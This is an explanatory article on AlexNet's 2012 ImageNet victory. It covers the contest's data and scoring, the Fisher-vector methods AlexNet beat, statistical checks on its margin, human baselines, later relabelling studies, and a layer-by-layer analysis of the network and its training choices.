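# AlexNet: the 2012 ImageNet result and its NeurIPS 2022 Test of Time Award

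## What was the ImageNet contest, and how were images classified before 2012?

In October 2012, a neural network later known as AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. Ten years later NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, gave the paper describing it the Test of Time Award, as Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*.

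The contest centered on image classification, which means naming an object in a photograph from its pixels alone. People do this easily, but it is hard for a program because two photographs of the same canoe can differ in almost every pixel when the light, angle or background changes.

### Building ImageNet

ImageNet is a database of web photographs, each labelled with the name of an object it shows. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges those sets in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest.

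To find candidate photographs, the builders typed each category's synonyms into several image search engines. The engines returned at most a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so the builders ran more queries, adding words from higher up the hierarchy ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translating the terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Search results contain many mistakes, so people had to check them. The builders paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare batches of candidate images with a definition of the category and mark which ones contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and finer distinctions needed more votes. Deciding whether a cat is a Burmese might take five people, far more than deciding whether it is a cat. For each category, the builders had at least ten workers vote on an initial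 sample, then used the level of agreement to decide how many votes the remaining images needed.

The labels were accurate. An independent group rechecked images from 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the labels were right, and the organisers found 5 errors in 1,500 of the contest's test photographs. These checks covered only whether the named object was present. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple that nobody had recorded, so the scoring rules had to allow for unlabelled objects.

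### The contest and its scoring

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, or ILSVRC, began in 2010. The organisers modelled it on PASCAL VOC, an older yearly competition that had 20 categories and 19,737 images that year. ILSVRC used 1,000 ImageNet categories, chosen so that none contained another, which meant "dog" and "whippet" could not both be categories. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, to test whether programs could make fine distinctions.

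The 2012 contest had 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per category. Teams could check their systems on another 50,000 labeled validation images that they had not trained on. The final ranking used 100,000 test images, 100 per category. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), the reprint of the AlexNet paper, gives 150,000 test images instead. Russakovsky and colleagues list that number for the 2010 contest, on which the Toronto team ran most of its experiments. The official 2012 rules (ImageNet, 2012) also mention 150,000 photographs, but that total includes both validation and test images.

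Teams received the training data in June 2012 and the test photographs, without labels, in July. They had until 30 September to submit their guesses. Besides classification, the contest had a localisation task, in which a program also had to draw a box around the object, and a task restricted to telling dog breeds apart.

For classification, each program could offer up to five guesses per photograph. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the five:

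error = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

Here N is the number of test images, Cᵢ is the correct label of image i, and cᵢⱼ is the program's j-th guess for it. d is 0 when the guess matches the label and 1 otherwise. Taking the minimum over the five guesses counts an image as correct if any of them matches its label.

Suppose the label is "strawberry" and a program's five guesses are apple, fig, strawberry, lemon, and bowl. The five values of d are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Their minimum is 0, so the image adds nothing to the error. Under the stricter top-1 error, which uses only the first guess, the same answer counts as a mistake.

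The organisers allowed five guesses because an image could show several objects but carried only one label, and a program had no way of knowing which object that label named. Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. The rule also helps a program that cannot tell two breeds of terrier apart, since it can list both. Russakovsky and colleagues nevertheless found that the entries ranked in the same order under top-5 error, top-1 error and a third measure, which penalised confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two dogs.

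Difficulty varied widely between categories. In their workshop slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012) averaged the top-5 error over submissions. The average was 0.2% for geysers, 1.2% for odometers and 88% for ladles, and it was nearly as high for hatchets and spatulas.

### The pipeline that won before 2012

The winners of 2010 and 2011 used the same general method. They described small patches of the photograph with a hand-designed formula, condensed the thousands of patch descriptions into one long list of numbers, and gave that to a simple classifier. The 2010 winner, a team from NEC, and the 2011 winner, a team from Xerox, differed in how they condensed the descriptions, with Xerox using Fisher vectors. This approach was routine by 2012, when the Oxford team called its own Fisher-vector entry a "conventional pipeline" in the team abstracts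 that ImageNet published with the results.

**Local features.** The usual patch description was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which the computer scientist David Lowe set out in 2004. It records the directions in which brightness changes across a patch. *SIFT descriptor*, a University of Washington lecture slide adapted from Lowe, describes dividing a 16-by-16-pixel window into a 4-by-4 grid of cells and building a histogram of eight directions in each cell, which gives 128 numbers. Lowe chose the grid and the directions himself, so they are not learned from data and are the same for every kind of object.

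In *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (2013), Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues shrank each large photograph to 100,000 pixels and took a patch every 4 pixels at five scales, which gave roughly 10,000 patches per photograph. They then cut each patch's SIFT list from 128 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

**The Fisher vector.** A classifier needs one list per photograph, not 10,000. An older solution, the "bag of visual words", sorted patch descriptions into clusters and counted how many of a photograph's patches fell into each. The Fisher vector keeps more than the count. It starts from a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds fitted to about a million patch descriptions. Cloud k has a centre μₖ, a spread σₖ and a weight wₖ. For each cloud the Fisher vector then records how far the photograph's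 patches lie from the centre, and how their scatter compares with the cloud's own:

centre part = 1/(T√wₖ) · Σₜ γₜ(k) · (xₜ − μₖ)/σₖ

spread part = 1/(T√(2wₖ)) · Σₜ γₜ(k) · [(xₜ − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1]

T is the number of patches, xₜ is the description of patch t, and γₜ(k) is the degree to which patch t belongs to cloud k.

Suppose each patch is described by one number, and a cloud has centre 10 and spread 2. One photograph has patches at 9, 10 and 11, and another has patches at 12, 13 and 14. Both have three patches in the cloud, so a count cannot separate them. The average offset from the centre, measured in spreads, is 0 for the first photograph and 1.5 for the second. Slides from Inria, the French computer-science institute, also describe how counts can agree while the position and scatter of the patches differ. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 images, Sánchez and colleagues scored a mean average precision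 of 46.9% with information equivalent to counts and 61.8% with the centre and spread parts (higher is better).

Some of that performance came from hand-tuning. For example, replacing each entry of a plain Fisher vector with the square root of its magnitude, while keeping its sign, raised the score from 49.6% to 57.9%.

With 64 numbers per patch, two parts per cloud and 256 clouds, the list for one photograph has 64 × 2 × 256 = 32,768 numbers. Sánchez and Perronnin at Xerox, in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, used up to 524,000 numbers, or 2 megabytes, per image. At that size, the 2010 contest data would have taken up about 2.8 terabytes, so they compressed the lists by a factor of 64 to 128, with little loss of accuracy. Longer lists helped more when there were many categories, as in the contest. Going from 16 clouds to 256 raised their top-5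 accuracy from 97.5% to 98.2% with 10 categories, and from 32.7% to 46.2% with 1,000.

The last stage was usually a linear support vector machine. For each category, it multiplies each entry of the Fisher vector by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training sets the weights so that photographs of that category score high and all others score low. The five categories with the highest scores, out of 1,000, become the five guesses. Training time for a linear classifier grows in proportion to the number of images, while for more flexible classifiers it grows somewhere between the square and the cube of that number. This made linear classifiers much more practical for 1.2 million images.

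This pipeline uses the labels only at the final stage. SIFT is fixed in advance, and the clouds are fitted to data without using the labels. If SIFT discards a detail that distinguishes a ladle from a spatula, no later stage can recover it.

### How a convolutional network differs

A convolutional neural network (CNN) starts from the pixels and learns its own features, using the labels to adjust every stage.

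The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small calculation that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A layer is a set of neurons that work on the same input, and its output is the input to the next layer. In a CNN, many neurons share the same weights. These shared weights form a filter, a small grid that the network applies at every position in the image. For example, a filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right has a large output where the image changes from dark on the left to light on the right, so it detects vertical edges. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones and can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners or textures.

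Using the same filter across an image greatly reduces the number of weights. A neuron connected to every value in a 256-by-256-pixel colour image needs 196,608 weights, while a 5-by-5 filter uses the same 75 wherever it is applied. This approach assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one part of a photograph is worth detecting in another. Krizhevsky and colleagues call these assumptions mostly correct.

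The network learns its filters during training instead of having people write them. Its weights start as random numbers, so its first predictions are useless. Training compares the predictions with the labels and computes a loss, a single number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss rises at a rate of 2 per unit increase in a weight, and the step size is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. This procedure repeats over the whole training set many times.

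A network with enough weights can fit its training images by memorising their quirks, and then fail on new ones. This is called overfitting, and it was a serious risk for AlexNet, which had 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images. A network is overfitting when its error on validation images stays high while its training error keeps falling.

The winning 2012 entry used two further techniques that affect how to interpret the results, an ensemble and pre-training. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged so that some of their mistakes cancel out. Pre-training means training a network on a larger dataset before training it on the contest data. ISI, the University of Tokyo team that came second, also combined models, though without neural networks. It added up the scores of several classifiers, each using a different kind of local feature.

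### Why vision researchers doubted neural networks

AlexNet's basic ideas all predated 2012. In the prologue to their 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall the excitement in the 1980s when several groups discovered that backpropagation could train networks with more than one layer of feature detectors. The results were disappointing, however. Networks with many layers, which should have been the most impressive, were very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that learning a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to a lack of labelled data and computing power.

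Most vision researchers, by this account, also objected on principle. They thought that a vision system needed careful design by someone who understood the task, and that showing a network labeled examples would never be enough. Around the time of the contest, according to the prologue, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of CNNs, and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

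The winners wrote the prologue after their victory, and in it they call the change that followed "overdue". People who doubted CNNs had better reasons than the prologue suggests. As the paper acknowledges, labelled image collections had until recently held only tens of thousands of pictures, and CNNs had required too much computation to use at scale on high-resolution images. Fisher vectors, meanwhile, took little compute to train and had just won the 2011 contest. But the prologue describes the state of the field accurately. Six teams appear in the 2012 classification results, and all five from outside Toronto built on Fisher vectors.

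## How large was the 2012 margin, and does it hold up?

The five teams that built on Fisher vectors finished with top-5 errors between 26.2% and 34.5%. The Toronto team, which entered as SuperVision, submitted two sets of predictions, and both beat every rival by more than nine percentage points. Most teams have several entries in ImageNet's official results. The table shows each team's best, plus SuperVision's second.

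| Team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| SuperVision (Toronto), with extra training data | 15.315% |
| SuperVision, contest data only | 16.422% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | 26.172% |
| Oxford | 26.979% |
| Xerox and Inria | 27.058% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.576% |
| Inria Grenoble and Xerox | 34.464% |

The margin is usually given as about 10.9 percentage points, the difference between the error rates of SuperVision's better entry and ISI's (26.172 − 15.315 = 10.857). On 100,000 test images, SuperVision made 15,315 mistakes and ISI made 26,172, so SuperVision made 41% fewer. But two of the networks behind the 15.3% entry were pre-trained on ImageNet's Fall 2011 release, a much larger collection than the contest supplied, while ISI used only the contest images. When both teams use only the contest images, the margin is 26.172 − 16.422 = 9.75 points, or 37% fewer mistakes.

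Russakovsky and colleagues use the 16.4% figure to compare winners across years because they count only entries trained on the supplied images. It is also the better figure for judging the method. The 15.3% entry won the contest, though, and its extra data should not have included the test photographs, since the organisers collected new ones that were not in the published ImageNet.

Either margin dwarfs the differences among the closest rivals. ISI, Oxford and the Xerox–Inria team finished within 0.9 points of one another.

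### How much came from averaging and extra data?

Both SuperVision scores come from ensembles, so part of the lead could reflect averaging instead of the network itself. Krizhevsky and colleagues give the breakdown in their paper. One network trained on the contest data had an error of 18.2%. Averaging five such networks brought it to 16.4%, and adding two pre-trained networks, for a total of seven, brought it to 15.3%. A single network therefore accounts for about 8 of the 10.9 points, averaging five for another 1.8, and the last step for 1.1. (The 18.2% is a validation score, but the team found that validation and test errors differed by no more than 0.1 points.)

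The last step combines the effect of extra data with two other changes. The two added networks were pre-trained on about 15 million images, but each also had an additional convolutional layer, and including them made the ensemble larger. Any of these changes could have lowered the error. One pre-trained network alone had an error of 16.6%, 1.6 points lower than the ordinary single network, but that comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the extra layer.

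ISI's score also came from several classifiers combined, so comparing it with a single network favours ISI, but the network still leads by 8 points. Oxford's simplest entry, which only trained classifiers on Fisher vectors, is a closer match for a single network. It scored 27.3%, about 9 points worse than the network.

### Could the lead be luck?

A different set of test photographs would have given slightly different scores, so Russakovsky and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate how much the scores could vary. They drew 100,000 images at random from the test set with replacement, so that some images appeared several times and others not at all, and recomputed each team's error. They repeated this at least 20,000 times and discarded the most extreme 0.1% of the results. The remaining results ranged from 16.04% to 16.80% for SuperVision without extra data and from 25.71% to 26.65% for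 ISI, a gap of at least 8.9 points.

A textbook formula gives almost the same answer. The standard error of an error rate p measured on N images is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

With p = 0.164 and N = 100,000, the standard error is 0.00117, or 0.117 percentage points. A 99.9% interval extends 3.29 standard errors to each side, or 0.39 points, which matches the bootstrap. If the two teams' scores are treated as independent, the 9.75-point gap between them is more than 50 times its standard error.

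Second place was less secure, because Oxford's interval of 26.53% to 27.43% slightly overlaps ISI's. SuperVision's two intervals do not overlap, so the improvement from its larger ensemble was also more than noise.

These intervals account only for chance in which photographs ended up in the test set, not for wrong labels or a test set that is unusual as a whole.

### Where the lead was largest

ImageNet also published a comparison of SuperVision and ISI by category. SuperVision was ahead in nearly all of them. Its biggest lead was 52 percentage points on weasels, followed by 39 on Great Danes and 36 each on spatulas and reels. ISI did worst on spatulas, getting 8% right, so SuperVision got about 44% right. SuperVision also did poorly in some categories, including ladles (31% correct) and muzzles (33%).

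ISI's largest wins were 6 points on fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chain-link fences, and 5 points on sea slugs. Each category had 100 test photographs, so a 6-point lead is six photographs. With that few photographs, the standard error of a single score can be as high as 5 points, so chance alone could explain these wins.

The localisation results were more mixed. SuperVision won with an error of 33.5% (34.2% without extra data), against 50.0% for Oxford. That gap is wider than the one in classification, and SuperVision led in 825 of the 1,000 categories. But Oxford did better across the 239 categories whose objects were hardest to locate, including small objects that can appear anywhere in the frame. For volleyballs, SuperVision classified and located the object correctly in only 1% of photographs, 65 percentage points behind Oxford.

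ISI won the dog-breed task, with a mean average precision of 0.323 against 0.310 for the Xerox–Inria team. The results list no SuperVision entry for this task, so ISI's win is not evidence that Fisher vectors were better at fine distinctions. The Great Dane result in the main task suggests the opposite.

### Did 2012 break the trend?

The table below compares the winning classification error in 2012 with those of other years. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover only entries that used just the supplied training data. Microsoft's ResNet won in 2015 and a network called SENet in 2017.

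| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in points | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.42% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 5.1 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 1.3 (two years) | 37% (two years) |

The error rate fell by far the most in 2012 in percentage points, but it fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015. The better measure depends on the question. Percentage points show how many more photographs a system gets right, but they make later progress look small, because a system with a 6.7% error rate cannot improve by 9.4 points.

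The results from the early years are also not strictly comparable, because the categories changed. The organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011, removing ones such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear outline to draw a box around, and added the extra dog breeds in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the results comparable, since the number of categories and the amount of data stayed about the same.

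The 2012 contest may have been harder than the 2011 one. The Xerox group won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012 some of the same researchers, now working with Inria, reported that better training had improved their results by about 2% on the validation images, yet their error rate in the contest was 27.1%. If the new categories were harder, the table understates the 2012 jump. Comparing methods on the same images avoids this problem, and Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a network on the 2010 contest data. Its error rate was 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best published result with Fisher vectors. That margin of 8.7 points is close to the one in 2012.

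In 2020, AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, examined whether the jump was a discontinuity, meaning progress far ahead of the earlier trend. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* draws a line through the best results of 2010 and 2011 and calculates how many years ahead of that line the 2012 result was.

The error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, the 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about 3 years ahead. Removing a given number of points is usually harder when the error is already small, so AI Impacts also did the calculation with the logarithm of the error and with its reciprocal, which put AlexNet 4 and 6 years ahead. All three results were below the 10 years that AI Impacts required for a substantial discontinuity.

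This verdict is fragile because the earlier trend rests on only two points. AI Impacts acknowledges that two points cannot show whether the trend was linear, and the categories also changed between them. If the 2010 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 28.2%, the earlier trend would have been flatter, and the reciprocal measure would put AlexNet about 12 years ahead, over the ten-year threshold. The analysis shows that 2012 was a jump of several years on any of these measures, but it cannot settle whether the jump was larger than ten years.

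### How AlexNet compared with people

AlexNet did not reach human level, although some people claim it did. Its top-5 error was roughly three times the usual human benchmark of about 5%.

For that benchmark, Russakovsky and colleagues report results from only two annotators, who chose up to five of the 1,000 categories for each photograph with the help of example images. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error of 5.1%. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. Even the second annotator did better than SuperVision, which had an error of 15.3%. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.8% on the first annotator's images, slightly worse than that annotator's.

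The 5.1% human error rate partly reflects what the annotator knew, so it is not a limit on human eyesight. About 37% of the first annotator's mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog or species of monkey, and another 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. Someone who knew more about dogs would have scored better. The task was also slow, at about one image per minute.

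Untrained people do much worse. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people got between 74% and 89% of the images right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, at 84.7%, beat the median but not the best of the five. The participants were staff members and friends with no time limit, so their scores are only a rough guide to beginner performance. According to the same analysis, computers passed the 5.1% error benchmark in 2015.

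A larger experiment puts that date later. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues relabelled 40,000 images so that a photograph could have several correct answers, then tested five trained people. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 object categories, people were still 4 percentage points ahead of the best model on the original images and 10 points ahead on a newly collected set.

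### New photographs and corrected labels

The newly collected set comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had tested their systems on the same ImageNet photographs for years and might have tuned them to those photographs. Recht and colleagues therefore repeated the original collection process to build a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr, an image-sharing site, at around the same time as the originals, and had Mechanical Turk workers check them. They then ran 67 models on both sets.

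Every model did worse on the new images. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 79.1% to 67.4%, and the best Fisher-vector system's fell from 55.7% to 42.6%. But the ranking of the 67 models barely changed, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place and the Fisher-vector system in 65th. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder photographs rather than to tuning. On a version of the test set with easier images, AlexNet lost only 3.2 points and again finished one place above the Fisher-vector system.

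This experiment probably overstates the gap. No public code existed for a Fisher-vector system as good as those of 2012, so Recht and colleagues wrote their own, and its accuracy was 17% below the published level. ISI got 73.8% of the contest images right, compared with 55.7% for the reimplementation. Still, a model's accuracy on the old images predicted its accuracy on the new ones very closely, so a Fisher-vector system as strong as ISI's would probably also have stayed behind AlexNet.

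Label errors are a more serious problem for ImageNet than the organisers' estimate of 0.3% suggested. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images from scratch, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The test images probably have similar problems, since the organisers collected both sets together and split them at random.

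Part of the difference comes from stricter rules. Volkov and colleagues marked only objects that stand out at first sight, so a label that names something tiny in the background can count as wrong. They also revised the definitions of some categories. Other errors are plain mistakes, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", or an American sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper. Workers who only had to confirm that a photograph showed a certain snake could easily have missed errors like the viper label. The exact error rate remains uncertain. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, puts it at 11.1% using the new labels and 15.7% using an earlier relabelling, and the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

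Only an extreme pattern of label errors could reverse the ranking. Correcting the wrong labels changes scores only on the images that have them. If 12% of the labels are wrong, the corrections would have to shift the gap between SuperVision and ISI by 9.75/0.12, or about 81 percentage points, on those images to cancel the 9.75-point lead. At a label error rate of 15.7%, the shift would still have to be 62 points. Giving credit for additional objects in a photograph could also change the scores, though it would help both teams.

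Nothing in the 2026 results suggests a shift of that size. Volkov and colleagues did not test AlexNet or Fisher vectors, but the four conventionally trained classifiers in their study gained between 0.05 and 1.2 points of top-1 accuracy from the new labels and kept the same order. Guo found that wrong labels are concentrated among photographs that every model misses. In one test, 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong had a wrong label. If ISI and SuperVision both missed such images, these added equally to their error counts and did not affect the margin.

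Wrong labels matter much more for the later winners than for AlexNet. If about 12% of the test labels are wrong, a system with a top-5 error of 2.25% must have included the wrong label among its five guesses for at least four-fifths of those images. Some of the progress after 2012 may reflect networks learning the habits of ImageNet's labellers. Small differences between networks and people are also hard to interpret when error rates are only a few percent.

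## How did the network work, and which parts mattered?

AlexNet has eight layers with learned weights. The first five are convolutional and the last three are fully connected, meaning each neuron takes input from all the outputs of the previous layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues started all eight from random weights and trained them together, using only photographs and their labels.

### From a photograph to 1,000 probabilities

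The program shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels long, cuts out the central 256-by-256 square and subtracts the average of the training images from it. A 224-by-224 patch of this square then enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

The first layer has 96 filters. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels in all three colours and moves across the patch 4 pixels at a time. Each filter produces a map, a grid of numbers that are large where the patch matches the filter's pattern. Max pooling then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest number in every 3-by-3 window, so the exact position of an edge matters less.

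The next four layers apply filters to the maps from the layer before, with more pooling after the second and fifth. This leaves 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers each produce 4,096 numbers, and the last layer produces 1,000 scores, one per category. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With only three categories and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The five most probable categories become the network's five guesses.

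The 4,096 numbers just before the final layer summarise the whole photograph for a simple classifier, as the Fisher vector did in the older pipeline, but training has shaped them to separate the categories. The team also used them to find similar pictures, by retrieving the training images whose numbers were closest to those of a test photograph.

### Checking the sizes

The paper's stated input size does not fit its first layer. A filter that moves across an image in fixed steps has this many positions in each direction:

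positions = (input width − filter width) / step + 1

With a 224-pixel input, the first layer's output width would be (224 − 11)/4 + 1 = 54.25, which is not a whole number. With 227 pixels, it is exactly 55. Either the real patches were 227 pixels wide or the program added three pixels of padding.

A first layer 55 positions wide is consistent with the rest of the network. Pooling reduces 55 positions to (55 − 3)/2 + 1 = 27, and in their October 2012 workshop slides Krizhevsky and colleagues list 186,624 neurons for the second layer, which is 27 × 27 × 256. They list 253,440 for the first layer, but 55 × 55 × 96 is 290,400. The listed number is probably a slip, since it equals 55 × 48 × 96.

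The filter sizes also determine the number of weights. Each first-layer filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, so the layer's 96 filters have 34,848 in total.

| Layer | Filters or neurons | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,848 |
| 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,200 |
| 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 884,736 |
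| 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,552 |
| 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,368 |
| 6 | 4,096 neurons | 4,096 | 37,748,736 |
| 7 | 4,096 neurons | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| 8 | 1,000 neurons | 1,000 | 4,096,000 |

The convolutional layers have about 2.3 million weights and the fully connected layers about 58.6 million, or 96% of the total. Layer 6 is so large because each of its 4,096 neurons has a separate weight for each of the 9,216 inputs.

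Most of the computation happens in the convolutional layers, because they reuse the same weights at every position. According to the slides, the network has 630 million connections, each of which takes one multiplication. The fully connected layers use each weight only once per image, so they account for less than a tenth of that total.

### What each choice contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues compared the network with and without several of its features, mostly on the 2010 contest data. The table shows how many percentage points each feature lowered the error rate by.

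| Feature | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the middle layers | about 2 | not given |
| Larger network on two graphics cards | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging predictions over ten patches | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random colour changes | over 1 | not given |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The paper gives no error figures for three important features: the ReLU function, dropout and random cropping. But the team ranked ReLU first among the architecture's new or unusual features, and reported substantial overfitting when either dropout or random cropping was left out.

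### ReLU and the two graphics cards

The standard function inside each neuron had been tanh, a fixed S-shaped curve that flattens out near −1 and 1. AlexNet instead used max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that use this function are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs.

The choice of function affects how fast a network learns. When backpropagation passes an error signal back through a neuron, it multiplies the signal by the slope of this function. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so only about 1% of the signal reaches earlier layers. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for any positive input. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in 10 categories, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the same network with tanh.

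That test measured speed on an easy dataset. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas, 2016) later compared the functions on ImageNet itself. It used a close copy of AlexNet, with 128-pixel images and half as many neurons in the two large fully connected layers so that each run took about a day. The network's first guess was right 47.1% of the time with ReLUs, 38.9% with no such function, and only slightly more often than that with tanh. (The network with no such function still had max pooling, so it was more than a chain of weighted sums.) A newer function, ELU, beat ReLU with a similar amount of computation, but the differences among ReLU and its close variants mostly disappeared once the network used batch normalisation, a later technique that rescales each layer's outputs using their average and spread over a batch of images.

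The team also made such a large network practical by training it on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built for 3D graphics that do many multiplications at once. Each GTX 580 card had only 3 GB of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the filters on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Filters in layers 2, 4 and 5 take input only from maps on their own card, so they are 48 or 192 maps deep instead of 96 or 384.

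The 1.7-point gain in the table comes from a comparison with a one-card network that had half as many filters in its convolutional layers. It measures the benefit of a bigger network and is little evidence that splitting one is a good idea. Splitting the network got around a memory limit. The version in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*, part of a widely used machine-learning library, has no split.

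### Normalisation, pooling and depth

Response normalisation makes neighbouring filters compete. After the ReLU step in the first two layers, the network divides each output a by a number that grows with the outputs of nearby filters at the same position:

b = a / (2 + 0.0001 · S)^0.75

S is the sum of the squared outputs of five adjacent filters, including the one in question. If a filter's output is 100, the result is about 44 when its four neighbours are at 0 and about 23 when they are also at 100. A filter therefore counts for more when it responds alone. The team fixed the order of the filters before training, so which ones are neighbours is arbitrary.

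The team ranked this feature third, and it also cut the error of a small CIFAR-10 network from 13% to 11%. However, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG networks, reports that response normalisation did not improve results on the contest data and used more memory and time. Only one of the VGG networks included it.

VGG differs from AlexNet in depth and filter size, so the VGG result does not mean that the original measurement was wrong. Miller and colleagues (2022) found in *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet* that a related method did help AlexNet, most of all when combined with newer kinds of normalisation.

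Batch normalisation, one of those newer kinds, raised the accuracy of the reduced AlexNet that Mishkin and colleagues tested from 47.1% to 49.9% when placed after the ReLUs. It lowered accuracy in GoogLeNet when they changed nothing else, so the effect of normalisation seems to depend heavily on the network.

Overlapping pooling had the smallest effect in the table. Pooling windows traditionally sat side by side, but AlexNet's are 3 positions wide and only 2 apart, so neighbouring windows share a row or column. In the reduced AlexNet, overlapping windows did worse than plain 2-by-2 windows unless the network also padded the edges of the maps. This is probably because, on the smaller images, overlapping windows left final maps of 3 by 3 without padding and 5 by 5 with it, while plain windows left maps of 4 by 4. In the full AlexNet, both arrangements give maps of the same size, so the 0.3-point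 gain from overlapping could still be real. The VGG networks went back to plain windows.

Depth had a larger effect. Removing any one of the middle layers cut top-1 accuracy by about 2 points, even though the largest convolutional layer, the third, has only 1.5% of the weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded that depth was important. But the third layer applies its weights at 169 positions, which takes about 150 million multiplications, so removing it also removes a lot of computation, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of depth. The later VGG networks stacked more layers and used 3-by-3 filters instead of AlexNet's 11-by-11 ones.

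### How the team limited overfitting

The team's first remedy for overfitting was to vary the images the network saw during training. The program cut a random 224-by-224 patch out of each 256-by-256 image and sometimes flipped it left to right. By the team's count, this multiplied the training set by 2,048 (32 × 32 positions, in two orientations), although patches from the same photograph are very similar. Without the random patches, the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

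To classify a test photograph, the program ran the network on the four corner patches, the central patch and the mirror image of each, then averaged the ten sets of probabilities. This lowered the top-1 error from 39.0% to 37.5% and the top-5 error from 18.3% to 17.0%. The method needs no extra training, but the network has to run ten times per photograph.

The team also varied the colours of the training images. It used principal component analysis to find the three directions in which the images' red, green and blue values vary most. Each time an image came up, the program added a random amount of each direction to all of its pixels. This trained the network to recognise objects despite changes in lighting. Colour is still useful for recognition, as Mishkin and colleagues found that training on greyscale images lowered their network's accuracy by more than 5 points.

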